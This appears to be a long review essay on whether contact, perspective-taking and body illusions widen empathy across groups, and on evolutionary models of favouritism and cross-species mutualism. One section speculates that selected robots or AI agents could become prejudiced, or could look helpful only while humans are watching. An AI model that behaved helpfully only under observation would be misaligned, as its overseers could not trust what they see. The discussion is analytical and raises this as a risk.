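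Activity in the right anterior insula tracked the model's prediction errors. Men with a stronger signal there later showed a larger change in their response to the pain of Balkan people. A brain signal that tracked their growing warmth towards the helper statistically accounted for this link. On this account, people come to like someone who treats them better than they expected, and the liking makes them respond more to the pain of others like him.

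The paper also claims that two good experiences may be enough. The signal during the first two acts of help predicted the later change, while the signal during the third and fourth didn't. But every man went through all 20 trials before the researchers measured his response again, so the effect of two acts alone is unknown. The model also makes early trials stand out, because if two men see the same decisions, the gap between their expectations shrinks by 30% with each trial, leaving about a sixth of it after five. The paper reports that the signal in the first five trials explained 62.5% of the variation in the later change, but its reported regression implies about 39%.

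A bigger problem is that the men with a Swiss helper didn't deal with a Balkan man again until the end. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being helped by an outsider from the effect of spending 20 trials with one or depending on one. A third group, with a Balkan partner who rarely helped, would have made this clearer.

It is also uncertain how much the men's concern changed. Those whose insula responded more strongly to Swiss people's pain at the start scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others (a correlation of 0.39), which is some reason to treat the response as affective empathy. But the researchers didn't give participants a chance to help a Balkan man, and they couldn't repeat the measurement later because of the elaborate cover story.

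People can also learn empathy from how others react. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, applied a similar model to people who watched someone else respond to painful videos. Seeing strong empathy raised the observers' empathy, and seeing weak empathy lowered it. Social experience can therefore narrow empathy as well as widen it. According to the University of Würzburg, all the participants were women, whereas all those in the Swiss experiment were men.

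### Students who live abroad

Students who move to another country have longer and more ordinary contact than people who are helped by a stranger while lying in a scanner.

*Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases* (Ellwood, 2022) describes an experiment with 35 White students from North America and Western Europe who were studying in Beijing. Some had been in China for two to four weeks and others for six to 36. The students looked at White and Asian faces with neutral or pained expressions while researchers recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The recent arrivals responded more to pain on White faces, while those who had stayed longer responded more to pain on Asian faces.

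The students' accuracy followed the same pattern. Recent arrivals were better at telling pained from neutral expressions on White faces, and the other students were better at it on Asian faces. Telling these expressions apart is cognitive empathy, which may be what changed. The two groups had similar implicit attitudes towards Asians, so the researchers think the students had learnt to read Asian faces rather than come to like Asians more. Contact may work in more than one way, since growing warmth seemed to matter in the Swiss experiment. Better face-reading can't explain that result, because participants saw only symbols.

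The reversal is surprising because a student who has spent 20 years among mostly White faces and 20 weeks among mostly Chinese ones is still more familiar with White faces. Familiarity alone should have narrowed the gap without reversing it. Perhaps the students paid more attention to the people they now dealt with every day. But the researchers compared two small groups and didn't follow anyone over time, so students who chose a long stay may have differed from the others before they left home.

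Cao, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2015), in *Racial bias in neural response to others' pain is reduced with other-race contact*, studied Chinese students who had moved to Australia between six months and five years earlier. On average, the students' anterior cingulate still responded more to the pain of people of their own race. But students who reported more everyday contact with people of another race responded more strongly to those people's pain, regardless of how close the relationships were.

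This suggests that people don't have to make friends with outsiders to respond more to their pain. Rats, by contrast, didn't become more likely to free rats of another strain after merely meeting them every day. But the human result is a correlation, so students who already felt more for people of other races may have sought more contact with them. Neither study of students abroad tested whether anyone helped.

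### From teammates to strangers

Outside the scanner, research on contact mostly measures prejudice rather than empathy. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was weak, at about −0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in prejudice. Most of the studies didn't assign people to contact, so part of the correlation may arise because tolerant people seek out other groups.

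Random assignment deals with that problem. For *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Contact generally still reduced prejudice, but it had much weaker effects on racial and ethnic prejudice than on other kinds, such as prejudice against people with disabilities. None of the studies measured racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, whose views are presumably the hardest to change.

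In *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christians displaced by ISIS to all-Christian football teams or to teams that also had Muslim players. Christians on the mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award and to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were also more likely to train with Muslims.

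The effect lasted, and it reached Muslims who had not been teammates, but it didn't clearly extend beyond football. Players from mixed teams were not much more likely to attend a mixed social event or to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city. Their attitudes towards Muslims didn't consistently improve either. They may have come to enjoy the company of Muslims who play football but not of Muslims in general, or they may have liked Muslims more but still felt unsafe in Mosul. The trial measured cooperation, which doesn't show whether the players felt more empathy, since someone can enjoy training with a person without being moved by his suffering.

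An older study from Sri Lanka measured something closer to empathy. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) followed up young people from different ethnic groups a year after they had attended a four-day workshop together. The participants reported more empathy for the other ethnic groups than comparable people who hadn't attended, and they gave more money to help poor children from another group. Because they gave real money to strangers, this is better evidence of wider sympathy than a change in the insula. But the researchers had not assigned people to the workshop at random, so those who attended may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

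Goodwill toward one person may be difficult to extend to a whole group, because people have to keep in mind that the person belongs to that group, and reminding them can also bring out the bias. *Free Your Mind*, a review of ways to overcome biases in conflicts, describes an experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians each rated their own side's pain as worse when the researchers drew attention to group membership. A Christian player who forgets that his teammate is Muslim may like him more easily, but he is less likely to conclude anything about other Muslims.

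### Imagining another person's point of view

Perspective-taking is much easier to arrange than a football league, because the outsider doesn't have to be there. Researchers usually give people a story about someone in trouble and tell them to imagine how that person feels. Sometimes they ask them to imagine how they themselves would feel in the same situation. Researchers may tell a comparison group to stay objective, or give it no instruction.

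In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson and colleagues played students an interview with a young woman who had AIDS. Students who imagined her feelings reported more concern for her, and more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS in general, than those who tried to stay objective. In another experiment, students who imagined the feelings of a convicted murderer showed little immediate change in their attitudes towards murderers. But in a seemingly unrelated phone survey one or two weeks later, their attitudes towards murderers were more positive than those of the comparison group.

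The measured benefit of perspective-taking depends heavily on the comparison group, however. McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments of this kind for *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* People who tried to stay objective felt less concern than people given no instructions, but people who tried to imagine the other's feelings did not feel significantly more. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from asking the comparison group to stay objective, which suppresses concern they would otherwise feel. That default concern may be weaker for an outsider than for a sympathetic young woman.

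Perspective-taking can also make people behave worse. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Epley, Caruso and Bazerman asked people to divide a limited resource, such as fish from a shared stock, with rivals. Those who considered their rivals' point of view said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more, apparently because it had reminded them that their rivals might be greedy. Considering an outsider's point of view may therefore make people who are competing with him more self-protective.

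Imagining another person's view does not reliably help people understand it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which people judged things such as emotions from faces, whether someone was lying, or what their spouse would like. People who tried to take the other person's perspective were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so, though they sometimes felt more confident. Accuracy improved when people could ask the other person questions. When people imagine someone's view, they rely on what they already believe, which is a particular problem with an unfamiliar group, about whom they may have many false beliefs.

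Perspective-taking seems better at protecting concern for others than at creating it. It also doesn't make up for not knowing what they feel, while contact at least gives people new information.

### A stranger's face, touched in time with one's own

Another approach is to change how similar an outsider's body feels to one's own. If someone sees a researcher stroke a rubber hand and feels simultaneous strokes on her own hidden hand, she may start to feel that the rubber hand is hers. The illusion also works, at least partly, with faces. Researchers can use it to test directly whether bodily likeness affects how people respond to others.

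In *Embodying an outgroup*, Fini, Cardini and colleagues (2013) had 30 white women in London each watch a film of a Black woman's face for two minutes. Every three seconds, a cotton bud touched the face on the screen and another touched the viewer's cheek in the matching place, either in time with the film or out of time. When the touches were in time, the women agreed more that the face resembled theirs or felt like their own, though their average ratings were still slightly below zero.

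The researchers measured how well the women could detect faint electrical pulses on both of their cheeks, not how they responded to pain. People detect such pulses better when they see fingers touch a face than when the fingers stop short of it, as though seeing the touch makes their own skin more sensitive. The table gives this improvement in percentage points.

| Face on the screen | Before touch in time | After | Before touch out of time | After |
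|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Black | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

None of the averages rose, but the paper still concludes from differences between the women that sharing touch improves the response to outsiders. After touch in time with the film, women with more implicit bias gained more from seeing the Black woman's face touched (a correlation of 0.48). But the change from before to after was more weakly correlated with bias (0.33), and that correlation was not statistically significant. At best, the illusion helped the most biased participants.

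It also didn't make the women like the outsider more. They rated her as equally attractive and about equally trustworthy whether or not the touches had been in sync. But Riečanský and colleagues note that in other experiments, people who experienced the illusion with a face often reported more positive attitudes towards its owner, and that several studies found less implicit bias in white people after they felt that they had a dark-skinned hand or, in virtual reality, a dark-skinned body. A change in implicit bias may not affect whom people help, though.

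Riečanský and colleagues returned to the films of a needle entering a hand. Their 29 white participants put their right hand in a box, and a flat screen on top showed the filmed hand where their own would be. This setup involved no touch and produced only a weak illusion. Participants rated how much the filmed hand seemed to be theirs, and in the same place as theirs, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 2.0 for white hands and 1.1 for Black hands.

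The researchers recorded the mu rhythm, a pattern of brain waves over the areas for movement and touch that weakens when people move or see someone in pain. Relative to the cotton swab, the needle weakened it more than it had in an earlier group who watched the same films on an upright screen. But participants found the needle films less unpleasant than the earlier group had, the opposite of what one would expect if they were sharing more of the pain. The racial bias found in the earlier group didn't appear in the new one, but a direct comparison couldn't confirm that the new set-up had reduced it. The two groups also came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

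Even the stronger brain response may not be empathy. Riečanský and colleagues suggest that participants' brains may have treated the filmed hand as part of the space around their own body and prepared to defend it, which would be a reaction to a threat to themselves. Singer's definition of empathy requires knowing that the pain belongs to someone else, and an illusion that blurs the two bodies could make this harder. Neither experiment gave participants a way to stop the needle or help the person on the screen, so it is still unknown whether feeling that a body is partly one's own makes people more willing to look after its real owner.

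## Simulated populations in which favouring one's own group evolves

Contact with outsiders may change whom people feel for, but it doesn't explain why they favoured their own group to begin with. Individuals who did so may have left more descendants. Researchers can't rerun human evolution to check, so they simulate populations of agents that help, reproduce and die by fixed rules, and see which kinds become common. Because these agents don't feel anything or understand each other, the simulations measure only help and can't show whether empathy would evolve along with it.

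### Hamilton's rule and visible marks

In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others can spread even though helpers pay a price. Selection favours help when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's gene than a random member of the population is. It is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin and 0 for a random stranger.

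Suppose a bird can feed another bird's chicks, saving three of them but raising one fewer of her own. If the other bird is her sister, r × b is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so a gene for helping sisters this way would spread. If the other bird is a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, so a gene for helping cousins this way would die out.

Animals can't measure relatedness directly, but they can use a sign of it. In a valley where families rarely move away, two people with the same unusual surname are probably related, so someone who helped only people with her own surname would mostly help kin. A visible mark can work the same way if parents pass on both the mark and the habit of helping. It stops working if many individuals have the mark without the habit, because they receive help and give none.

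### Four colours on a grid

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) tested whether a meaningless mark could support favouritism. Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, with at most one agent per cell. Each agent has one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. The four possible strategies are to help everyone, help nobody, help only your own colour, or help only other colours. Agents don't remember past meetings or know each other's reputations.

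In each round, a new agent with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Every agent starts the round with a 12% chance of reproducing. It then decides whether to help each of its neighbours (up to four). Helping lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the recipient's by three. Offspring go into an empty cell next to the parent and inherit its traits, each of which has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

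For example, a red agent that helps only reds might have a red with the same strategy to its north, a red that helps nobody to its east, a blue that helps everyone to its south, and an empty cell to its west. The agent helps both reds, which lowers its chance of reproducing by 2 percentage points. Its northern and southern neighbours help it, and each adds 3 points. Its chance of reproducing is now 12 − 2 + 6 = 16%. If it reproduces, the empty cell will almost certainly hold another red that helps only reds.

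With the same neighbours, the agent would have had an 18% chance of reproducing if it helped nobody and 15% if it helped everyone. Selfishness therefore gives an agent its best chance in a single round. But offspring live next to their parents, so a selfish agent soon has selfish neighbours. The table gives an agent's chance of reproducing after it meets just one neighbour.

| Agent's strategy | Neighbour has the same colour and strategy | Neighbour has another colour and helps nobody |
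|---|---|---|
| Help only own colour | 14% | 12% |
| Help everyone | 14% | 11% |
| Help nobody | 12% | 12% |
| Help only other colours | 12% | 11% |

Agents that help only their own colour do at least as well as any others in both situations. They can still lose to a selfish agent of their own colour, which has a 15% chance of reproducing after such a meeting, while its helper has 11%. Selfish reds may therefore spread through a red area. But once most of their neighbours are also selfish reds, they reproduce more slowly than nearby blues that help other blues, and those blues take over the empty cells.

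Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times, for 2,000 rounds each. By the end, about 76% of agents helped only agents of their own colour, compared with the 25% expected if strategy made no difference.

The success of helping depends on local reproduction. With these costs and benefits, Hamilton's rule requires a relatedness above 1/3 for helping to spread. Neighbours of the same colour can reach that because many are parents, offspring or siblings. If offspring were placed in random cells, a red agent's red neighbours would usually be unrelated to it. Colour would then be a poor guide to who was likely to help, and selfish agents would have the advantage.

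Colour may also matter less to cooperation than it seems to. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) found that agents cooperated more when the groups were removed from the model. This could be because neighbours are mostly relatives, in which case agents don't need colour to direct their help, and using it leads them to refuse help at the borders between groups. Bausch also found that the original results were sensitive to assumptions about geography. Hammond and Axelrod claimed that favouritism can be necessary for cooperation only where helping greatly lowers the helper's chance of reproducing. Their model is better evidence that favouritism can spread without any history of conflict than that cooperation usually needs favouritism.

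### Groups that fight

Agents on the grid can refuse to help outsiders but can't attack them. Choi and Bowles (2007) added war in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Each agent in their model is either altruistic towards its own group or not, and either hostile ("parochial") or tolerant towards other groups. They call the combination of altruism and hostility parochial altruism.

Altruism and hostility to other groups are each a disadvantage on their own. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but all 26 members of the group share it, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant agent gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, while a hostile agent gains nothing. Hostile agents that aren't altruistic provoke other groups and lose the benefits of trade, but won't risk their lives in a war.

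Only parochial altruists fight. Suppose they make up 70% of one group and 40% of another. If relations turn hostile, the chance of war is 30%, the difference between those shares, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger group wins, 75% of the losing group's survivors (2.5 times the difference) also die, and the winners' offspring replace them. Otherwise the war is a draw and no one else dies.

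A parochial altruist would leave more offspring by giving up either trait. The two traits can still spread together because wars usually break out between unequal groups, and the group with more parochial altruists tends to win. Most of the agents that benefit from a parochial altruist's sacrifice are therefore parochial altruists too. This has the same effect as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, although the agents don't recognise or prefer relatives.

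The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents were altruistic and about 15% were hostile. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and three-quarters of the meetings between groups were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer by making the groups more alike.

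Choi and Bowles showed that genes for the two traits could have spread together if groups fought often enough. They point out that they haven't shown that people have genes for either trait.

### How much war the argument needs

In the warlike state, 3.6% of the simulated population died in war each generation. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, estimated the real figure from burial sites and from studies of hunter-gatherers. On average, war accounted for about 14% of all deaths. He then calculated the highest cost that altruists could bear without dying out:

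highest cost = 4 × δ × λ × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

In this formula, δ is the share of deaths due to war, λ is how strongly a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of surviving a conflict, F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is group size. Bowles derived it from a version of Hamilton's rule in which genetic differences between groups take the place of relatedness. For the Tiwi of northern Australia, he used δ = 0.10, λ = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26, which gives a cost of about 0.064. This is high, since without competition between groups, a cost of only 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

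In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) disputed that such societies were warlike. They examined all 148 deadly incidents in the main early accounts of 21 mobile hunter-gatherer societies. Where it was clear who had killed whom, 55% of incidents involved one killer and one victim. Many were fights between two men over a woman, revenge killings, or quarrels over things such as insults or stolen honey. About a third arose from disputes between groups, and three-quarters of those took place among the Tiwi.

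Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that his argument requires some groups to fight sometimes and groups with more altruists to win more often, but doesn't require war to cause most killings. He is right that the two sides measured different things. Suppose a society has 100 deaths, of which 20 are killings, and five of those killings happen in war. War then causes only a quarter of the killings but 5% of all deaths. With the other Tiwi values unchanged, altruists could still bear a cost of about 0.032.

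Bowles also objected that the sample left out settled hunter-gatherers, some of whom fought a great deal, and that colonial and other states had probably suppressed fighting in the societies it included. He acknowledges problems with his own sample too. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish on burials with signs of violence, and skeletons often can't show whether the killer was an outsider.

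The result depends as much on λ as on the number of war deaths, so agreeing on that number wouldn't settle the matter. Bowles says there is no way to estimate λ for hunter-gatherers. If λ were 1 rather than 2, altruists could sacrifice only half as much, however many people died in war.

*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review, mentions other explanations for human cooperation, such as that people may have needed each other's help to raise children and find food. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, report that most scholars now find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's account implausible. They consider a cultural version still open, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

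To test the model's assumptions, Böhm and colleagues asked people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and an outsider. In one study, 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could also pay to benefit their own side and harm the other. Fans who were more generous to fellow fans paid more, as did those who more strongly favoured fellow fans over rivals. This fits the idea that the two traits contribute separately to conflict, though together with age and gender they explained only 12% of the variation in what fans paid.

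The same fans' choices also give some reason to doubt that altruism and hostility usually go together. Those who were more generous to fellow fans tended to treat rivals more equally when their own money wasn't at stake (correlation 0.46). Across all five studies, the most common combination was generosity with equal treatment of both groups. This doesn't rule out the simulation's warlike state, but most participants didn't resemble its parochial altruists.

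### Prejudice as a badge

Prejudice can spread without groups fighting. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) simulated agents that practise indirect reciprocity. An agent that helps another gains a good reputation, which leads others to help it, whereas in direct reciprocity it would expect the recipient to repay the favour.

The simulation has 100 agents, usually in five equal subpopulations that differ in a fixed trait. Each agent also has a level of prejudice from 0 to 1. Its group consists of the agents who share both its trait and its level of prejudice, and it discounts the reputation of everyone else. The rule for helping evolves too, and the most successful rule was to help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own.

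Suppose an agent with a reputation of 2 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. If the agent's prejudice is 0.25, it counts the outsider's reputation as 3 and helps. If its prejudice is 0.75, it counts that reputation as 1 and refuses. The agent's group applies the same discount, so it doesn't penalise the refusal, but the agent's reputation in the wider population may suffer.

After every 5,000 opportunities to help, some agents copy the strategy of another agent, either from their own group or from the whole population. They are more likely to copy one that has gained more from being helped than it has lost by helping. Small random changes introduce prejudice into a population that starts without any. Prejudiced agents avoid the losses from helping outsiders but still receive help from their own group, so others copy them. Many of the outsiders that unprejudiced agents help then don't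 help them, which increases the advantage of being prejudiced.

Whitaker and colleagues found that prejudice stayed lowest when agents dealt mostly with outsiders, because agents then needed a good reputation in the wider population. Average prejudice also fell when agents copied from the whole population, though highly prejudiced agents still appeared occasionally. The table shows three ways the population reached about the same level of cooperation, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

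| Share of dealings within own group | Share of copying within own group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

Cooperation therefore didn't require much prejudice. Nor did prejudice prevent it, since highly prejudiced agents cooperated within their own groups.

Having more subpopulations helped too, but only when about 90% of dealings were with outsiders. In a mostly prejudiced population, the few unprejudiced agents with the same trait belong to one group, and may have no unprejudiced outsiders to help them. With several subpopulations, unprejudiced agents in one can get help from those in another, but this does them little good if they rarely meet.

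Copying from the whole population could also spread prejudice. When one subpopulation had 90 agents and the other had ten, prejudice took hold more easily in the smaller one, and agents in the larger one then copied it. These agents copy whatever has worked for another agent and don't come to like outsiders, whereas the Swiss men may have come to like their Balkan helpers.

### Whether machines would evolve the same way

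Whitaker and colleagues suggest that autonomous machines could become prejudiced in this way, because the simulated agents need so little intelligence. The agents don't need to hold beliefs about outsiders or dislike them. But the result depends on how agents gain from each other and on who copies whom, and these assumptions fit some machines much better than others.

These simulations would fit delivery robots from several companies that share charging points. Suppose a robot that isn't in a hurry can let another charge first, and each robot can see how often others have given way. Every night, each company gives its robots the settings of the one that made the most deliveries. A robot that gives less weight to how often other companies' robots have given way spends less time waiting and makes more deliveries, so its settings spread. Within months, the robots might routinely refuse to give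 way to outsiders, although no engineer had told them to.

The companies could prevent this in ways the simulated agents can't. Engineers can fix the setting at zero and block changes to it, whereas in the simulation random changes keep bringing prejudice back. They could also count a robot's courtesy to outsiders when choosing which settings to copy. But someone would have to notice the problem first, and they might not, because the delivery figures would look good.

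The assumptions fit household robots less well. The number of copies of a household robot depends mainly on how many people buy it, not on how much help it gets from other robots. If a robot made its owner wait for lunch so that the neighbours' robot could charge, she could return it and warn her friends. Selection by buyers should therefore favour robots that look after humans, or at least appear to.

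However, buyers select for what they notice and care about, and they may not be the people a robot affects most. The manager of a care home, for example, chooses the robots that residents live with. If a robot saves staff time by lifting people quickly and slightly roughly, the manager may order ten more. Selection would then favour a robot that serves its buyer at the expense of other humans, without any favouritism towards robots.

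Hamilton's rule predicts strong favouritism among identical robots only if helping one another leads to more copies of their software. Robots that run the same software have a relatedness of effectively 1, so under that condition one should help another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. But a robot vacuum cleaner that gives up its charger to an identical one next door doesn't make the factory produce more of them. If a company expands its most productive fleets, and teamwork makes a fleet more productive, helping within a fleet could spread.

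Robots wouldn't need war to become altruistic. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war matters because altruists leave fewer offspring than selfish members of their own group. A company can install the same software on every robot in a fleet, so a robot that wears out its motor helping another isn't outcompeted by a selfish one. The company can therefore make its robots cooperate with each other without making them hostile to outsiders.

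The delivery example is the more worrying one for AI, because developers can let many artificial agents interact, keep the successful ones and repeat this thousands of times before selling any. The behaviour that evolves would depend on whose help the agents need to succeed. If they gain only from each other, they have no reason to help humans who can't help them in return. If humans decide which agents to keep, agents that help humans can succeed, but so can agents that only look helpful while humans are watching.

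Similar bodies would matter in such a population only if they indicated something useful. Colour indicated strategy on the grid because agents inherited the two together. A robot's body is a poor guide to its strategy, since a warehouse arm and a humanoid can run the same software, and two identical humanoids can run different programs. Robots that evolved to favour their own kind would do better to sort others by software or maker, so a humanoid from a rival company could be as much an outsider to them as a human.

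## Care between unlike beings that depend on each other

In the simulations, agents had a lasting reason to help others only if they gained something from them. Robots and humans might each gain a lot from the other, as some animals with very different bodies already do. Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, and African birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. These partners mostly treat each other well, but it is harder to tell whether they care about each other.

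### The fish that would rather eat mucus

The best-studied cleaner fish, *Labroides dimidiatus*, lives on coral reefs and feeds on the parasites of other fish ("clients") that come to it to be cleaned. These parasites can cause disease, slow a client's growth and leave it with fewer offspring, according to *Gene losses, parallel evolution and heightened expression confer adaptations to dedicated cleaning*.

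The cleaner would rather eat the client's mucus than its parasites, and biologists count eating mucus as cheating. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, clients that can visit several cleaners typically swim off after a bite of mucus, while those with access to only one cleaner chase it. The paper models the clients that can leave. As the cleaner eats the parasites, mucus becomes more tempting by comparison, but the client also has less reason to stay and put up with a bite. Cooperation increases during a visit, as the title states, so the risk of losing the client seems to outweigh the growing temptation.

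*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* reports that well-fed cleaners cooperated more than hungry ones, both on the reef and in three experiments with real clients. This is unexpected if cleaners behave well because they depend on clients, since hungry cleaners need clients most. The researchers also replaced the clients with plastic plates that held two foods, and eating the one cleaners liked less stood for eating parasites. Well-fed cleaners ate more of this food, but they cheated when the better food was too tempting. Perhaps a hungry fish finds it harder to pass up food now for the sake of meals later.

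Fear of punishment may also keep cleaners from cheating. They live in pairs, and a male may punish a female that cheats. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* suggests that a male has less reason to punish his established partner, because harming her may reduce his own breeding success. The females may therefore have cooperated more with unfamiliar males because they had more to fear from them, rather than out of care.

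### The bird that leads people to honey

Greater honeyguides eat beeswax but can rarely get at it, because bees sting and often nest in holes high in trees. People can drive off the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but they have to find it first. A honeyguide chatters at a honey-hunter and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The hunter takes the honey, and the bird eats wax he leaves behind. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* estimates that the birds increase the rate at which Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania find nests by 560%, and that the Hadza get 8–10% of their diet with the birds' help.

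Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique call honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt. To test whether the call matters, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, played recordings of it on some walks with honey-hunters, and arbitrary human words or another bird's call on others. Compared with these sounds, the Yao call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a bees' nest that way from 17% to 54%. The birds also seem to learn the local call. In a later experiment that BirdGuides describes, honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times more likely to cooperate when they heard the local Hadza call than the Yao one, while those in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the Hadza one.

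Honeyguides can cheat, or scrounge, by eating wax from a nest that another bird found. In *Guides and cheats*, Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023) recorded 180 encounters with 91 honeyguides in Mozambique. Only 38% of the encounters involved guiding. Of the 91 birds, 47 only scrounged, nine only guided and 35 did both. Guiding still benefits the guide because it often gets to the best wax first. It did so at nine of 23 nests (39%), compared with about 6% expected by chance. *When wax wanes* adds that other wax-eating animals soon eat what is left, so a bird that arrives late may go hungry.

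Honey-hunters can cheat too. The Hadza don't repay the birds, but hide, bury or burn honeycomb to keep them hungry and so more willing to guide. Elsewhere, people say a cheated bird takes revenge by leading the hunter to a snake or a lion. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, found that honeyguides do occasionally lead people to other animals. In 2018 they did so on four of 108 hunts, three times to a snake and once to a dead bushbaby. But this was no more common where hunters had recently left the birds unrewarded. The sample was small, but the researchers also doubt that revenge could work, because a hunter deals with many birds over a large area and may rarely meet the same one twice. They think the birds misremember which places have bees.

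### Returning favours and having a stake

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual, even one of another species, if that individual is likely to return the help. He called this reciprocal altruism and gave cleaner fish as one example. It works only if partners meet repeatedly and can stop helping those who cheat.

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton worked out in 1981 how likely another meeting has to be. In a simple version of their model, two partners can each pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. Partners who help at first and then copy what the other did last time can hold their own against cheats when

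w × b ≥ c

Suppose helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives 6 to the recipient. For cooperating to do as well as cheating, the chance of another meeting must be at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, partners meet 1.5 times on average, and if they help each other, each gains 4 points per meeting, or 6 in total. A cheat also gains 6, all at the first meeting, because the partner then stops helping. If the chance of another meeting is higher than 1/3, cooperating gains more than cheating.

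Reciprocity explains the honeyguides' behaviour poorly, because any one bird may seldom see the same hunter again. The Hadza don't intend to repay the birds, though the birds usually still find some scraps. A honeyguide doesn't need a hunter to return the favour if it gets some wax anyway when he opens the nest for himself.

A second theory doesn't require favours to be returned. The biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed that an individual can have a stake in another's welfare, meaning that it does better when the other does better. Aktipis and colleagues call this fitness interdependence, where fitness means success in passing on genes. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, give the condition under which help pays as

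s × b > c

Here s is the helper's stake, the share of the recipient's gain that comes back to the helper. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the stake in place of relatedness. The recipient doesn't have to return the help or even know about it, as long as it keeps doing whatever benefits the helper.

Suppose the shepherd's dog has an infected paw. Treating it would cost her 3 in fees and lost work, and would be worth 10 to the dog. Her stake in the dog is 0.5 because it moves her flock, so she would gain 5 from the treatment, more than it costs her. She then buys a drone that can herd sheep, leaving the dog only to bark at strangers. Her stake falls to 0.2, so she would gain only 2, less than the treatment costs. The dog needs her as much as before because she still feeds it, but its dependence on her doesn't affect her calculation.

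Having a stake in what a partner does also differs somewhat from having a stake in its well-being. The Hadza have a large stake in the survival of honeyguides, but if a full bird guides less, feeding it works against their interests.

### From a stake to a feeling

The shepherd might well pay to treat the dog's paw even after buying the drone, because she is fond of the dog. Barclay and colleagues expect stakes to produce such feelings. If A's fitness depends on B, A should come to feel warmth for B and want to help. Psychologists measure this as how much A values B relative to herself. If she values B half as much as herself, she will help whenever B gains more than twice what she loses. The feeling makes a difference because it tracks the stake only imperfectly. If the shepherd's fondness fell as soon as the drone arrived, it would not help the dog.

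Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that human concern for others began when early humans could no longer feed themselves alone and had to forage together. They say each person then had a direct interest in the well-being of the others, because losing a partner could mean going hungry. People also avoided cheats, so being a good partner was an advantage. Those who cared about their partners would have done well without having to work out how useful each one was.

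In the main rival theory, Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes argue that human infants grew up with several carers and had to win their attention, which favoured social skills from an early age. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, try to combine the two theories. Both theories start from dependence, but a baby needs its carers far more than they need it. If the rival theory is right, mutual need between adults may not have been what first made humans so cooperative.

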